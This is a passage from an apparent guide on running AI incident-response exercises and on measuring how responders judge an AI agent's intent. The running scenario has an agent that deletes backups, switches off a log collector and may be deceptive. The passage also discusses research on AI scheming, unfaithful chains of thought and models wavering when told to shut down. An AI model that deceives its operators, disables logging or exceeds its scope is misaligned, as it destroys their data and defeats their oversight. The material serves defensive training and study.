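- Have someone outside the exercise watch the network traffic, with the authority and the means to cut the agent off.

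Participants can also cause real harm. Someone who thinks the alert is real could withdraw the company's actual model, phone a regulator or warn customers. The contact list should therefore contain only numbers that the exercise staff answer, and participants' exercise accounts should have no access to live systems.

Everyone in the exercise needs a word they can say to stop play. Ready Scotland's *Exercise activity* uses "Safeguard" to suspend an exercise when a player is injured and "Terminate" to end it early. If the exercise uses a live agent, the word has to stop the software as well as the people, so the staff should rehearse the stop once. The Cabinet Office recommends that live exercises have a dedicated safety team whose head can stop play.

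The staff also need to be able to tell exercise events from real ones. FEMA's *Safe Exercise Best Practices* (2021) tells participants to begin and end every call and message with "this is an exercise". Ready Scotland and the NSW Government's *Conducting the exercise* both use the phrase "No Duff" for real emergencies during play. If the real storage system fails at minute 40, an engineer can say "No Duff" to tell colleagues that the failure isn't another inject. Some security staff should remain outside the exercise to handle real alerts.

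If a company uses AI agents, some of them may read its email. An agent might act on a message about deleted backups even if the header marks it as an exercise, so organizers should send exercise messages only through channels that working agents can't read.

Participants should give informed consent before the exercise. Besides the usual warning about uncertain causes and faulty records, they need to know that staff will keep their estimates and who will see them. Employees can't easily refuse a manager's request, so the company should promise to keep the estimates out of performance reviews and let people leave without giving a reason. For an unannounced exercise, it can ask for consent to an exercise within a period of several weeks, without naming the day.

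### The debrief and the hidden truth

The debrief starts at about minute 95 and lasts half an hour. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) allows 20 minutes after a four-hour tabletop, but here participants also have to review their estimates. The staff then hold their own meeting. Under CISA's schedule, they draft the report within three to four weeks, and who will correct what is decided at a meeting at five to six weeks.

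The facilitator should usually reveal the hidden truth, but only in the last ten minutes. People who know the ending tend to judge every decision by it. A participant who put recklessness at 90% after the first alert will look wise, although nothing on that card justified such confidence. If the group will play the second version, the facilitator can wait until after that to reveal the answer.

Once participants know the truth, the facilitator explains how each card came about, shows the table, and describes how a setup error could have produced the same six cards. In that account, a careful contractor would also have concluded that the hold had lapsed, because Operations had never updated it. This makes participants less likely to leave thinking the answer was obvious.

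Before the reveal, the facilitator asks:

1. What did you do before you had any theory of the cause, and what should you have done sooner?
2. Which card changed your estimate most? How likely was the same card if you were wrong?
3. Did you change your estimate after hearing other people's numbers, without any new evidence? Why?
4. Did the notice to customers make any claim about the cause that a later card contradicted?
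5. What probability of deception were you acting on at minute 80, and did your decision fit it?
6. Which record did you want and not get? Who holds the equivalent in your own company, and could you have it within an hour?

After the reveal, the facilitator asks:

7. Which of your decisions would you make again with only the evidence you had then?
8. Which clue did you misread, and would most of your colleagues have read it the same way?
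9. What one change to your own agents' permissions or logs would have made this morning easier? Who will make it, and by when?

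## Measuring responders' judgment and the errors it shows

A company can't measure how well its people judge intent if the AI in its exercises is always hostile. Suppose it runs ten such exercises, and one participant reports deception at the first alert each time without opening a log. That participant is right all ten times, and so is a colleague who reads every record closely. To tell them apart, the company also needs exercises in which the AI deceives nobody, so it can count how often each person wrongly reports deception (their false-alarm rate).

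Measuring judgment also requires more cases than an exercise like Tessel's, which produces one final verdict per person in two hours. Phishing researchers solve this by having each person judge dozens of emails alone. Responders could similarly judge a set of one-page log extracts with known causes, which would take a morning.

### Sensitivity and bias

A plain percentage of correct answers mixes up two things: how well someone tells deceptive cases from the rest, and how readily they call deception at all. Signal detection theory separates them. Suppose a responder judges 40 cases, of which 20 are deceptive. She calls deception in 16 of those 20, a hit rate (H) of 0.80, and in 6 of the other 20, a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.30. Her sensitivity, d′, and her bias, c, are:

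d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. (The spreadsheet function is NORM.S.INV.) Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, her d′ is about 1.37, compared with 0 for someone who guesses. Her c is about −0.16, and a negative c means she leans toward calling deception.

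A colleague has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. He also gets 30 of the 40 cases right, and his d′ is also 1.37, so he is equally skilled, but his c of +0.16 means he is more reluctant to accuse.

Which responder a company should prefer depends on how common deception is. Suppose, as in the storage company example, that withdrawing a harmless model means a loss of 2 and keeping a deceptive one a loss of 18, and that each responder withdraws the model whenever they call deception. If 5 of 100 incidents involve deception, her verdicts lead to a total loss of 75 and his to 65. If 20 of 100 do, the losses are 120 for her and 140 for him. So a lean toward one verdict isn't a fault in itself, though it may be easier to change than sensitivity. For phishing, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) concluded in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* that reducing people's response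 bias brings a greater net benefit than increasing their sensitivity.

The same arithmetic works for an AI model that sorts agents' logs. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators on whether an agent had done its task correctly. The judge passed 39.9% of the runs that people had failed and failed only 1.8% of the runs that people had passed. If failure is the signal, those rates give a d′ of about 2.35 and a c of about +0.92. The judge distinguishes good runs from bad ones fairly well, but it passes runs far too readily. Giving it the full policy document changed little.

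With twenty cases of each kind, these scores are too imprecise for ranking staff, since a measured hit rate of 0.80 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.92. If designers invented the logs, a high d′ may only mean that the responder shares their idea of how a deceptive agent behaves. Real transcripts would be better material if investigators had tested the causes of the behavior by rerunning the model, but there aren't many of these.

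### Scoring probabilities, and scoring decisions separately

Tessel's participants write down percentages, which can be graded directly with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. People get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes deception is 30% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, against 0.30 for saying 0% and 0.25 for saying 50%.

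The evaluator squares the distance for each of the five explanations and adds the results, so scores run from 0 to 2. In the first Tessel version, where the true explanation is recklessness, a participant whose last card matched the designers' table would score 0.13. One who put 20% on each explanation would score 0.80, and one who put 90% on deception and split the rest evenly would score 1.76.

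A single card shows little about a participant's judgment, however. The participant who put recklessness at 90% after the first alert, with no evidence, would score about 0.01. The score becomes informative only when averaged over many cases, as lucky and unlucky confident guesses start to cancel out.

Evaluators should score what people decided separately from what they believed. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, did this with a 40-email test in which participants said how malicious each email seemed and whether they would keep it, trash it or find out more. The distinction matters because Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that people perform differently when judging a message than when choosing how to respond to it. At Tessel, someone who votes to keep the model after putting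 deception at 2% may have misread the logs, but someone who casts the same vote after putting it at 40% has ignored the directors' threshold, which more practice with logs won't correct.

### Whether two readers agree

When nobody knows the true cause, evaluators can still check whether people who read the same record reach the same verdict. If they don't, at least some of them are wrong.

Some of the evidence closest to AI incident response comes from people who grade the records of AI agents, and they often disagree. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents as coworkers in an organization, and two human reviewers reached the same verdict on 73.9% of its checks. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* found that annotators agreed least on whether the agent had complied with policy, a question similar to whether the storage agent stayed within its scope.

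Raw agreement can also be misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the other. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) had people judge whether an agent had checked its own work, and the answer was usually no. Two people who each said no at random in 93% of cases would agree 87% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.29. Whether an agent checked its work seems like a question of fact, and it is easier to judge than why the agent deleted something.

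Agreement after discussion is much weaker evidence that people independently reached the same judgment. *CoworkerBench*'s two reviewers agreed on every check in 150 of 157 runs after discussion, but by then they had also seen an AI judge's rulings. To learn whether five people read a log the same way, an evaluator has to collect their cards before they talk, as Tessel does.

### Changing one clue at random

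Suppose one team at Tessel suspects deception and another doesn't. The difference might come from a clue or from a suspicious head of security. To measure the clue's effect, the organizers give every team the same scenario except for one card, which has two versions, and toss a coin to decide which version each team gets. Over many teams, the coin tosses spread suspicious people evenly between the two groups, so a lasting difference between the groups must come from the card.

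The change note suits this well. The designers' estimate of deception was 4.6% with the sentence about the log collector and 17.6% without it, a gap of 13 points. Whether an experiment can detect that gap depends on how much teams' estimates vary for other reasons. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 26 points, the gap is half a standard deviation, written as d = 0.5 (unrelated to d′).

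Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, calculated that a study needs 64 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed per group is roughly 16 divided by d². In a team exercise, this is the number of teams, because people who have talked to each other no longer give independent answers.

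| True effect (d) | Gap, if estimates vary by 26 points | Teams per version | People, at five per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 points | 394 | 3,940 |
| 0.5 | 13 points | 64 | 640 |
| 0.8 | 21 points | 26 | 260 |
| 1.0 | 26 points | 17 | 170 |

Hardly any organization has 640 people who respond to AI incidents, and those who play early may tell the others what happens. RAND completed 52 runs in a year, spread over nine scenarios. Even if every run had used one of two versions of the same scenario, 52 runs would have been enough to reliably detect only an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger.

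An exercise needs fewer teams if the two versions of a card go to different people in the same room and everyone writes an estimate before anyone speaks. Each person's estimate then counts as a separate data point, and 26 teams of five are enough to detect an effect of d = 0.5. This works best on the first card, before discussion has made the team's opinions more alike. The briefing has to warn people that their copies may differ.

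### Judging intent by the size of the harm

Most of the evidence on particular errors comes from survey respondents, students, forensic examiners and intelligence analysts. A little comes from people who read AI agents' records, but none of the experiments below tested people whose job is to respond to AI incidents.

In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave two groups of people a story about a company chairman who approves a plan to raise profits. In both versions, the chairman says he doesn't care how the plan affects the environment. When the plan harmed the environment, 82% of readers said he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped the environment, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally.

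Knobe had only 78 respondents. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population, each randomly assigned one story. The harm was called intentional by 90.5% and the help by 7.5%. The size of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether someone held a managerial position, but not with personality.

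Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake or just how the word "intentional" works, but it is a problem for responders either way. The chairman is much like a reckless agent. If nine people in ten call his side effect intentional, someone writing an incident report could say the agent "intentionally destroyed the backups" and mean that it was reckless, while a regulator could take the same words to mean that it was malicious.

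It isn't clear that the effect applies to software. *You Did That on Purpose!* found it for a human and an android robot but not for a humanoid robot, and suggests that it grows as robots become more human-like. A cloud agent has no face, but it resembles a human in writing fluent first-person sentences.

A related error is outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. Participants may rate the engineer's choice to let the agent run as foolish only because the backups were lost. Tessel's late reveal is meant to limit this bias.

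Organizers can test for both errors by changing one card between two versions of the exercise, so that a complete copy of the dispatch database turns up on a retired server in one version and the data is permanently lost in the other. The agent's records are the same in both, and it didn't know about the server, so the copy is no evidence about its motive. If responders' estimates of deception are higher when the data is lost, they are inferring intent from the harm.

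### Holding to the first label

The name first given to an incident, such as "intrusion" or "failed cleanup", may influence what people find afterward. The best experiment on this comes from police work. Nina Sunde and Itiel Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners the same evidence file about a leak of confidential information. According to The Justice Gap, they had four to five hours to analyze it, and some received a background story that pointed strongly to guilt, weakly to guilt, or to innocence. Others received only the basic facts.

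The stories changed what the examiners found. Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* reports that examiners led to believe the suspect might be innocent found the least evidence of guilt, and those told of a motive found the most. Consistency between the examiners was also low, according to Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias*. With 53 people divided among several stories, each group was small, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size. The examiners also never had to give up a label when contrary evidence arrived, as responders do in an incident that unfolds over hours.

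Reviewers of AI agents' records face the same risk. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, reviewers could see a program's labels as they worked, and for 67 of 90 records they confirmed all the labels in one step instead of answering each question. Their agreement can't show that the labels were right, though they may well have been.

Labels also affect published counts of AI misbehavior. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts shared on the social network X and identified 698 "scheming-related" incidents over six months. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that developers or users don't want, but "scheming-related" also covers open misbehavior that might be a precursor to it. The storage agent's behavior could be counted as scheming-related if it recklessly ignored a note. Users often post the screenshots with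 a comment explaining why they think the behavior is scheming, so whoever assesses them is in much the same position as the examiner who has heard about a motive.

*A Hierarchy of Expert Performance* (Dror, 2016) proposes eight measurements for finding where experts' judgment goes wrong. An evaluator checks whether experts are consistent and whether irrelevant information sways them, both between experts and within the same expert over time, and separately for what they observe and what they conclude. In an exercise, half the participants could receive the first alert under the heading "Suspected intrusion" and half under "Cleanup job failed". Each person would then list what the log contains before writing down any cause. If the two groups' lists match and their causes differ, the heading has affected only their interpretation, but if the lists differ, it has affected which entries they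 noticed.

### Missing what is rare

Someone who investigates 100 strange actions by AI agents and finds that all of them were setup errors will probably expect the next one to be a setup error too. Psychologists have studied this kind of expectation mostly with image searches. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss a target 40% of the time or more when it appears in 10% of images or fewer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that people who search for rare targets become more reluctant to report one, so hits and false alarms both fall. In signal detection terms, their criterion (c) rises.

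Security research also provides some evidence. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had three groups sort emails, of which 20%, 5% or 1% were malicious, depending on the group. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* discusses their experiment in arguing that infrequent attacks give the attacker an advantage.

Many obvious remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several: making people wait before they answer, showing them which parts of the image they haven't looked at, splitting the image in two, and recording them on video. Having a second person search as well has had mixed results.

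Planting known cases seems to work. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only 10% of which contained one. When the researchers mixed in displays they controlled and gave feedback after each of these, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. An earlier version of the method did increase false alarms. Airport scanners similarly project fictitious weapons into images of passengers' bags.

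However, when students had to look for both a T and an O, the planted displays mainly helped them find whichever letter those displays contained more often. Reading logs is very different from looking for letters, but if the result carries over, staff who practice on agents that delete logs may get no better at noticing agents that fake them. The students also saw many planted displays, 50 extra for every 250, while an annual exercise with one deceptive agent gives far less practice. Planted cases could instead go into the routine review of agent alerts, where a reviewer might see one every week.

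Becker and colleagues think planted cases work by making the target seem more common than it is. A reviewer who believes that one agent in five is deceptive, when the true rate is one in a hundred, will miss fewer deceptive agents but wrongly accuse more honest ones. Given how the storage company weighs these two mistakes, it might accept that trade-off when deciding whether to withdraw a model, but not when deciding whether to make a public accusation.

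### Reading human motives into machines, or refusing to

Experiments have found that people can err in two directions about an AI's motives. Carro and Lagnado asked ordinary people in Britain and the United States about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In the basic version, a user asks the AI to generate money, and the AI decides on its own to hack the accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, 50 participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45.

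The second experiment, with about 160 people, is more important for responders. It had three versions.

| Version | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user orders the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek power, and hacks to get money | 73 | 49 |

The second row roughly corresponds to reckless task pursuit, and the third to an AI with a goal of its own. A company should react to them very differently, yet participants blamed the AI about equally in both cases, and their ratings of how far it had caused the harm didn't differ significantly. They weren't asked whether to withdraw the model, and they might have told the two apart if they had been. But a team that decides by how blameworthy the AI feels could easily treat recklessness as if the AI had its own goal.

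In a third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave instructions and a human carried them out. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. Here people made the opposite error and discounted the AI's contribution. Other research is also divided. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers erred, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more.

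The way a scenario presents the AI may also affect responders' judgment. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants watched short videos about language models and then rated them on 40 mental capacities. Presenting the models as companions changed the ratings. Calling the agent "our newest colleague" might do the same, so the wording should be identical in every version of the scenario. Suspicion can also spread from one AI to others. In *The AI Double Standard* (2024), an AI's immoral act made people judge AIs in general more harshly, but a human's immoral act didn't make them judge humans in general more harshly. Suspecting other agents too is reasonable when they run the same model, but much less so when they don't.

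Professional researchers may have the same weakness. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Then Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, doesn't define what would count as scheming, and describes results in exaggerated mental terms.

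One of their examples would make a good test of responders. A model ordered both to finish its work and to shut down may waver, which sounds sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another is better may waver too, but nobody worries about that. An exercise designer could write the same conflict into two scenarios, one about a shutdown and one about a dessert, and compare responders' estimates of how likely the model is to be deceptive.

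In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) add figures to the criticism. They had AI judges score one set of model answers, and between 3.7% and 12.9% of the answers counted as misaligned, depending on the judge and on how the researchers treated borderline scores. They don't dismiss the findings on deception and shutdown, but think many of them fit role-play or unclear instructions as well as intent.

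Critics of mental language also have a problem, because a responder who refuses to attribute beliefs to a model can't ask whether it deceived anyone. Deception means trying to make someone believe what one doesn't believe oneself. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a practical view, in which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior. It also warns that a language model's beliefs shift with context far more than a person's do. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor, whose villainy on stage reveals little about the person. The comparison is fair, but if a company's agent plays a villain while holding real passwords, the company still has to deal with what the agent does.

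Control conditions matter less when the aim is only to show that a failure can happen. Researchers do need them to estimate how often it happens or why, and the criticism seems right on this point. The institute's own 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 used mental language when it concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way, but it based this conclusion on hundreds of replays with edited facts.

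### Believing the agent's own account

The clearest example of this error comes from real responders at Anthropic, whose first verdict on the company's 2026 incidents relied on what the models had said they believed. Anthropic's automatic monitor flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions once it could no longer see the model's reasoning, which shows how persuasive such text can be to another AI. The effect on people reading the same log may be larger or smaller.

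A model's chain of thought can leave out what influenced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers slipped models a hint about the answer to a test question. The hint often changed the models' answers but appeared in their written reasoning only 20–30% of the time. They accept that scheming in a chain of thought is suggestive, and object only to taking it literally. Responders should likewise treat an innocent chain of thought as suggestive, but not take it literally.

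With little extra work, an exercise could test whether the order in which participants read the evidence affects their judgment. Half of them read the tool-call log first and estimate how likely it is that the agent meant harm, then read the chain of thought and estimate again. The other half read the chain of thought first. Both groups end up with the same evidence, so their final estimates should match on average. If those who read the chain of thought first end up trusting the agent more, the company has a reason to make its engineers read the log first.

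### Whether a structured method helps

Intelligence agencies have faced these problems for decades, and their best-known remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method is meant to stop people from collecting support for their first guess, so it seems well suited to an incident with five rival explanations.

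The trials have been disappointing. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, compared analysts who had recently trained in ACH, and used it on a probability task, with analysts from the same cohort who had neither trained in it nor received instructions to use it. The ACH group was slightly less accurate, and its probabilities were less consistent with each other. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined how the fifty analysts in that experiment had used the information. Those with ACH were less likely to take account of how common each possibility was to begin with. (The two papers share one experiment, so they don't count as two failures.)

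In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) then tested ACH with evidence of varying reliability, which is closer to a real incident, and again found it no better than using no technique. They also cite an experiment by Whitesmith in which ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived.

Tessel's cards suggest why. A switched-off log collector is consistent with both deception and recklessness, so both get the same mark, although the designers thought the clue was twice as likely under deception as under recklessness. The agent's wrong answer about the time is possible under all five explanations. An analyst could fill in the whole grid and end with a five-way tie. The grid also has no place for the starting probabilities, and Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH departs from the correct updating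 rule when those probabilities are far from equal. At Tessel, the starting probability is 6% for deception and 25% for a misread task.

None of these trials involved teams or AI incidents. A grid may still be useful as a list of what to ask for next, but responders shouldn't use it to reach their verdict.

Simple arithmetic did better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. The probabilities on Tessel's cards already add up to 100%, so its evaluator only has to average them. Suppose five participants put deception at 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 60%, for an average of 26%. If there was no deception, the average estimate gets a Brier score of 0.07, while the five individual estimates average 0.11. If there was deception, the scores are 0.55 and 0.59. The Brier score of the average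 estimate can never be worse than the average of the individual scores.

Averaging works best on estimates that people wrote down before they talked, when their mistakes are more likely to differ. It can't remove a mistake that they share. If all five responders wrongly take the loss of the backups as a sign of malice, their average will contain the same error.

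## Controlled studies of whether simulated practice carries over

A company that runs Tessel's exercise every few months may see its staff's Brier scores improve, which would show that they have become better at the exercise. The company still wouldn't know whether they would do better when a real agent deletes real backups. The effect of practice in an exercise on performance in a real incident is called transfer.

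The ideal experiment would give exercises to a randomly chosen half of a large group of companies, then compare how the two halves handled incidents over the next few years. AI incidents are too rare and too varied for this to be practical, so most of the useful evidence comes from studies of pilots, doctors, office workers and police officers.

### Feeling ready, doing well in a simulation and doing well for real

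Training can make people feel readier, perform better in another simulation, and perform better in real events. Companies want the last of these, but it is so hard to measure that claims about training often rest on the other two.

Training that improves one outcome may not improve the next. Imperial College London's *The Wrong Question in Immersive Learning* quotes a pilot study in which immersive video motivated students but didn't raise their exam scores. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, describe a technique for recovering from a fright in the cockpit. Pilots deliberately relax, say aloud what they can see, hear, feel and smell, and then question the information and assumptions they are using. The nineteen pilots who took the training became more confident, managed unexpected events better and said they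 planned to use the technique. But a follow-up found that only a small percentage had used it when something unexpected happened at work. The training was short, and some of their colleagues in the cockpit may not have had it. An engineer who has practiced judging an agent's motive could also find it hard to use that skill on a call with managers who haven't practiced it.

Airlines also show why real performance is hard to measure. As Hancock and colleagues point out, accidents are now so rare that even an excellent course can hardly reduce their number.

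Simulated practice can make people worse at the real task. *Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* explains that researchers can measure transfer by training some pilots only in aircraft and others partly in a simulator, then comparing how long each group takes to reach the same standard. In its illustration, five hours in a simulator might save two hours in the air, while five hours in a poor one might add ten. Staff who have met only lying AIs in exercises may likewise need to unlearn some of what they practised.

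The settings that researchers have studied differ from an AI incident in ways that affect learning. The entries below are rough.

| Setting | How often people face it | When they learn whether they judged correctly | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious airline emergency | Perhaps never in a career | Seconds to minutes | Usually two pilots |
| Phishing email | Often | Often never | One person |
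| Police encounter | Most shifts | Minutes, or never | One or two officers |
| AI agent's harmful action | Rarely, for most organizations | Weeks, or never | Engineers, managers and lawyers together |

### Pilots who knew what was coming

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies such as a stall or an engine failure. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they do in training, but pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies happened in an unfamiliar way.

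The researchers measured performance in simulation and didn't train anyone, so their experiment shows that skill from predictable drills may fail to carry over even to a slightly different simulation. It doesn't show that unpredictable drills would work better. Geven thought that ordinary drills leave out practice at recognizing an emergency in its many forms. An exercise with an obviously hostile AI leaves out much the same practice.

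A fresh briefing may not help much either. In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, airline pilots faced a surprise stall in a simulator. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the recovery procedure they had been briefed on, and fewer than half kept the nose down until the stall warning stopped. Tessel's participants get a page defining the five explanations, and they may well forget it at the first alert.

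In 2018, researchers in the Netherlands tested whether less predictable practice would help. They divided 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 17 years in the job, into two groups of ten, randomly except for a few changes to keep the groups balanced. Each pilot spent about half an hour in a simulator, flying an unfamiliar propeller aircraft and dealing with 14 engine and rudder failures.

The control group knew in advance what would fail and met the same problem several times in a row, while the other group knew only that something would go wrong. For the second group, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the side affected and the wind. After their first attempt at each problem, these pilots learned what had failed and how to respond.

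In the main test, every pilot flew a circuit at a new airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Four pilots in the control group lost control in flight. Because the groups were so small, the true difference could be from about 27 to 86 percentage points, though even 27 would be a large improvement from half an hour's practice.

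The pilots enjoyed the two kinds of practice about equally. On a scale of interest and enjoyment with a maximum of 49, the varied practice scored 44.7 and the predictable practice 43.9, so an organizer who asked only how people liked the session would have missed the difference. But on five-point scales, pilots who had the varied practice rated the failures in the main test as easier to understand (3.95 against 3.10) and less surprising (2.50 against 3.10).

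This is the best experimental support for varying what happens in an exercise. Every failure had a definite cause, and the pilots learned it within minutes, so the result supports changing the hidden cause from one exercise to the next and revealing it the same day, but not leaving it open for good. The researchers also withheld information, varied the details and mixed the problems at once, so they can't tell which of these helped. The test came shortly after the practice, so the benefit may not last.

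The benefit was also narrow. Before the main test, all the pilots faced an unrelated surprise, a false airspeed reading, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how they handled it. Varied practice apparently taught pilots about uneven thrust without making them better at handling surprises in general. Similarly, responders who practice on an agent that deletes backups may get better at judging other agents that exceed their scope, but be little better prepared for an incident in which hundreds of agents message each other.

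Pilots and AI incident responders both must work out what is happening from unclear signs during an incident. A pilot who chooses the wrong throttle setting soon feels the aircraft roll, but Anthropic took about six weeks to correct its first account of its models' behavior. Responders can't learn from mistakes they don't hear about, so they probably depend on the debrief more than pilots do.

### How much realism adds

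One possible argument for ambiguity is that it makes an exercise more realistic. Medical educators have spent years testing whether realism, which they call fidelity, makes simulations more effective. A high-fidelity simulator might be a computerized mannequin with a pulse, and a low-fidelity one a simple plastic torso.

*The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared more and less realistic simulators. The trainees were learning to interpret heart and lung sounds, perform surgical techniques, or manage complex problems such as cardiac resuscitation. Training on either kind of simulator consistently beat no training. Nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the more realistic one, and the average differences were only 1% to 2%. Every study measured performance, but not necessarily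 on real patients.

ICE Blog's *Simulation Research You Should Know About! Part Uno* calls the review "idiosyncratically selective" because it doesn't describe how the reviewers searched for papers. Small studies can also miss real differences, so a long list of nonsignificant results is weaker evidence than it seems. The tiny average differences are harder to dismiss. *A comparison of teaching modalities and fidelity of simulation levels* (2015) also found that video, low-fidelity and high-fidelity training in resuscitation produced equivalent outcomes, all better than lectures alone.

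One explanation is that "fidelity" mixes up two things. Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, propose dropping the word. They distinguish physical resemblance (how much a simulator looks and feels like a patient) from functional task alignment (how well the trainee's task corresponds to the real one), and want designers to shift their attention from the first to the second. For example, someone can practice tying surgical knots on a piece of string, because the finger movements are much the same. Their argument is based on a literature review, and no single experiment proves it.

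By this standard, ambiguity belongs in an exercise when dealing with it is part of the job. An engineer on call may have to judge an agent's motive from records that fit several explanations. Even a perfect copy of the company's monitoring screens simulates that job poorly if the agent admits its motive in the first log. Tessel's printed cards look nothing like a real log, but participants who use them have to compare explanations and decide before they are sure.

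If the medical findings hold for AI incidents, a company that wants to practice judging motive should pay for well-written clues before realistic screens. The important exception is that engineers should sometimes work from long logs, because their job includes finding the relevant line among thousands of others, and a card that picks it out removes that part of the task. A government minister will probably never open such a log, so including one would only make the exercise physically resemble someone else's job.

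Resuscitation also resembles incident response more than flying does, in that a larger team works together with incomplete information. But doctors usually have an agreed procedure for a stopped heart, and they can see whether it has started again. Nobody has such a procedure for deciding why an AI agent acted as it did. Grierson, Norman and colleagues warn in *Simulation-Based Education and the Challenge of Transfer* that transfer can be extraordinarily difficult even in medicine, and that making a simulation look realistic doesn't guarantee it.

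### Phishing training at a hospital system

Security researchers can test thousands of people during ordinary work by sending them fake phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large US hospital system.

The hospital randomly assigned the employees to five groups, and every employee received one fake phishing email a month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, which was either static or interactive and either general or about that email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error page.

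On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is tiny compared with the differences between emails: 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once. The compulsory annual security course did no better, since employees who had taken it recently were about as likely to click as those who had taken it long before.

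The employees were at their own desks and didn't know which emails were fake, so the outcome is much closer to real performance than a laboratory result would be. However, Ho and colleagues didn't measure how people responded to actual attackers.

Employees who didn't click received no training, and those who did click finished only 24% of their training sessions. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Ho and colleagues think this low engagement helps explain why earlier laboratory studies were more encouraging, since volunteers in one of them had spent 15 minutes on the training. Employees who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received interactive training but didn't finish. They may have been more careful to begin with, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because employees who finished a static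 session showed no such benefit.

This experiment is weak evidence against incident exercises. Tessel participants set aside two hours, so they can't skip the training by closing a page after ten seconds, and everyone practices, including those who would have judged correctly anyway. Recognizing a phishing email is also a quick decision that one person makes without consulting colleagues or receiving new evidence.

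The control group shows why improvement between exercises may not come from training. If the hospital had trained everyone and sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June, clicks would have fallen from about 31% to 2%, and the training would have seemed very effective. A team that does better in its second AI exercise may likewise have had an easier second exercise. Organizers can check by having half the teams play the two exercises in the opposite order.

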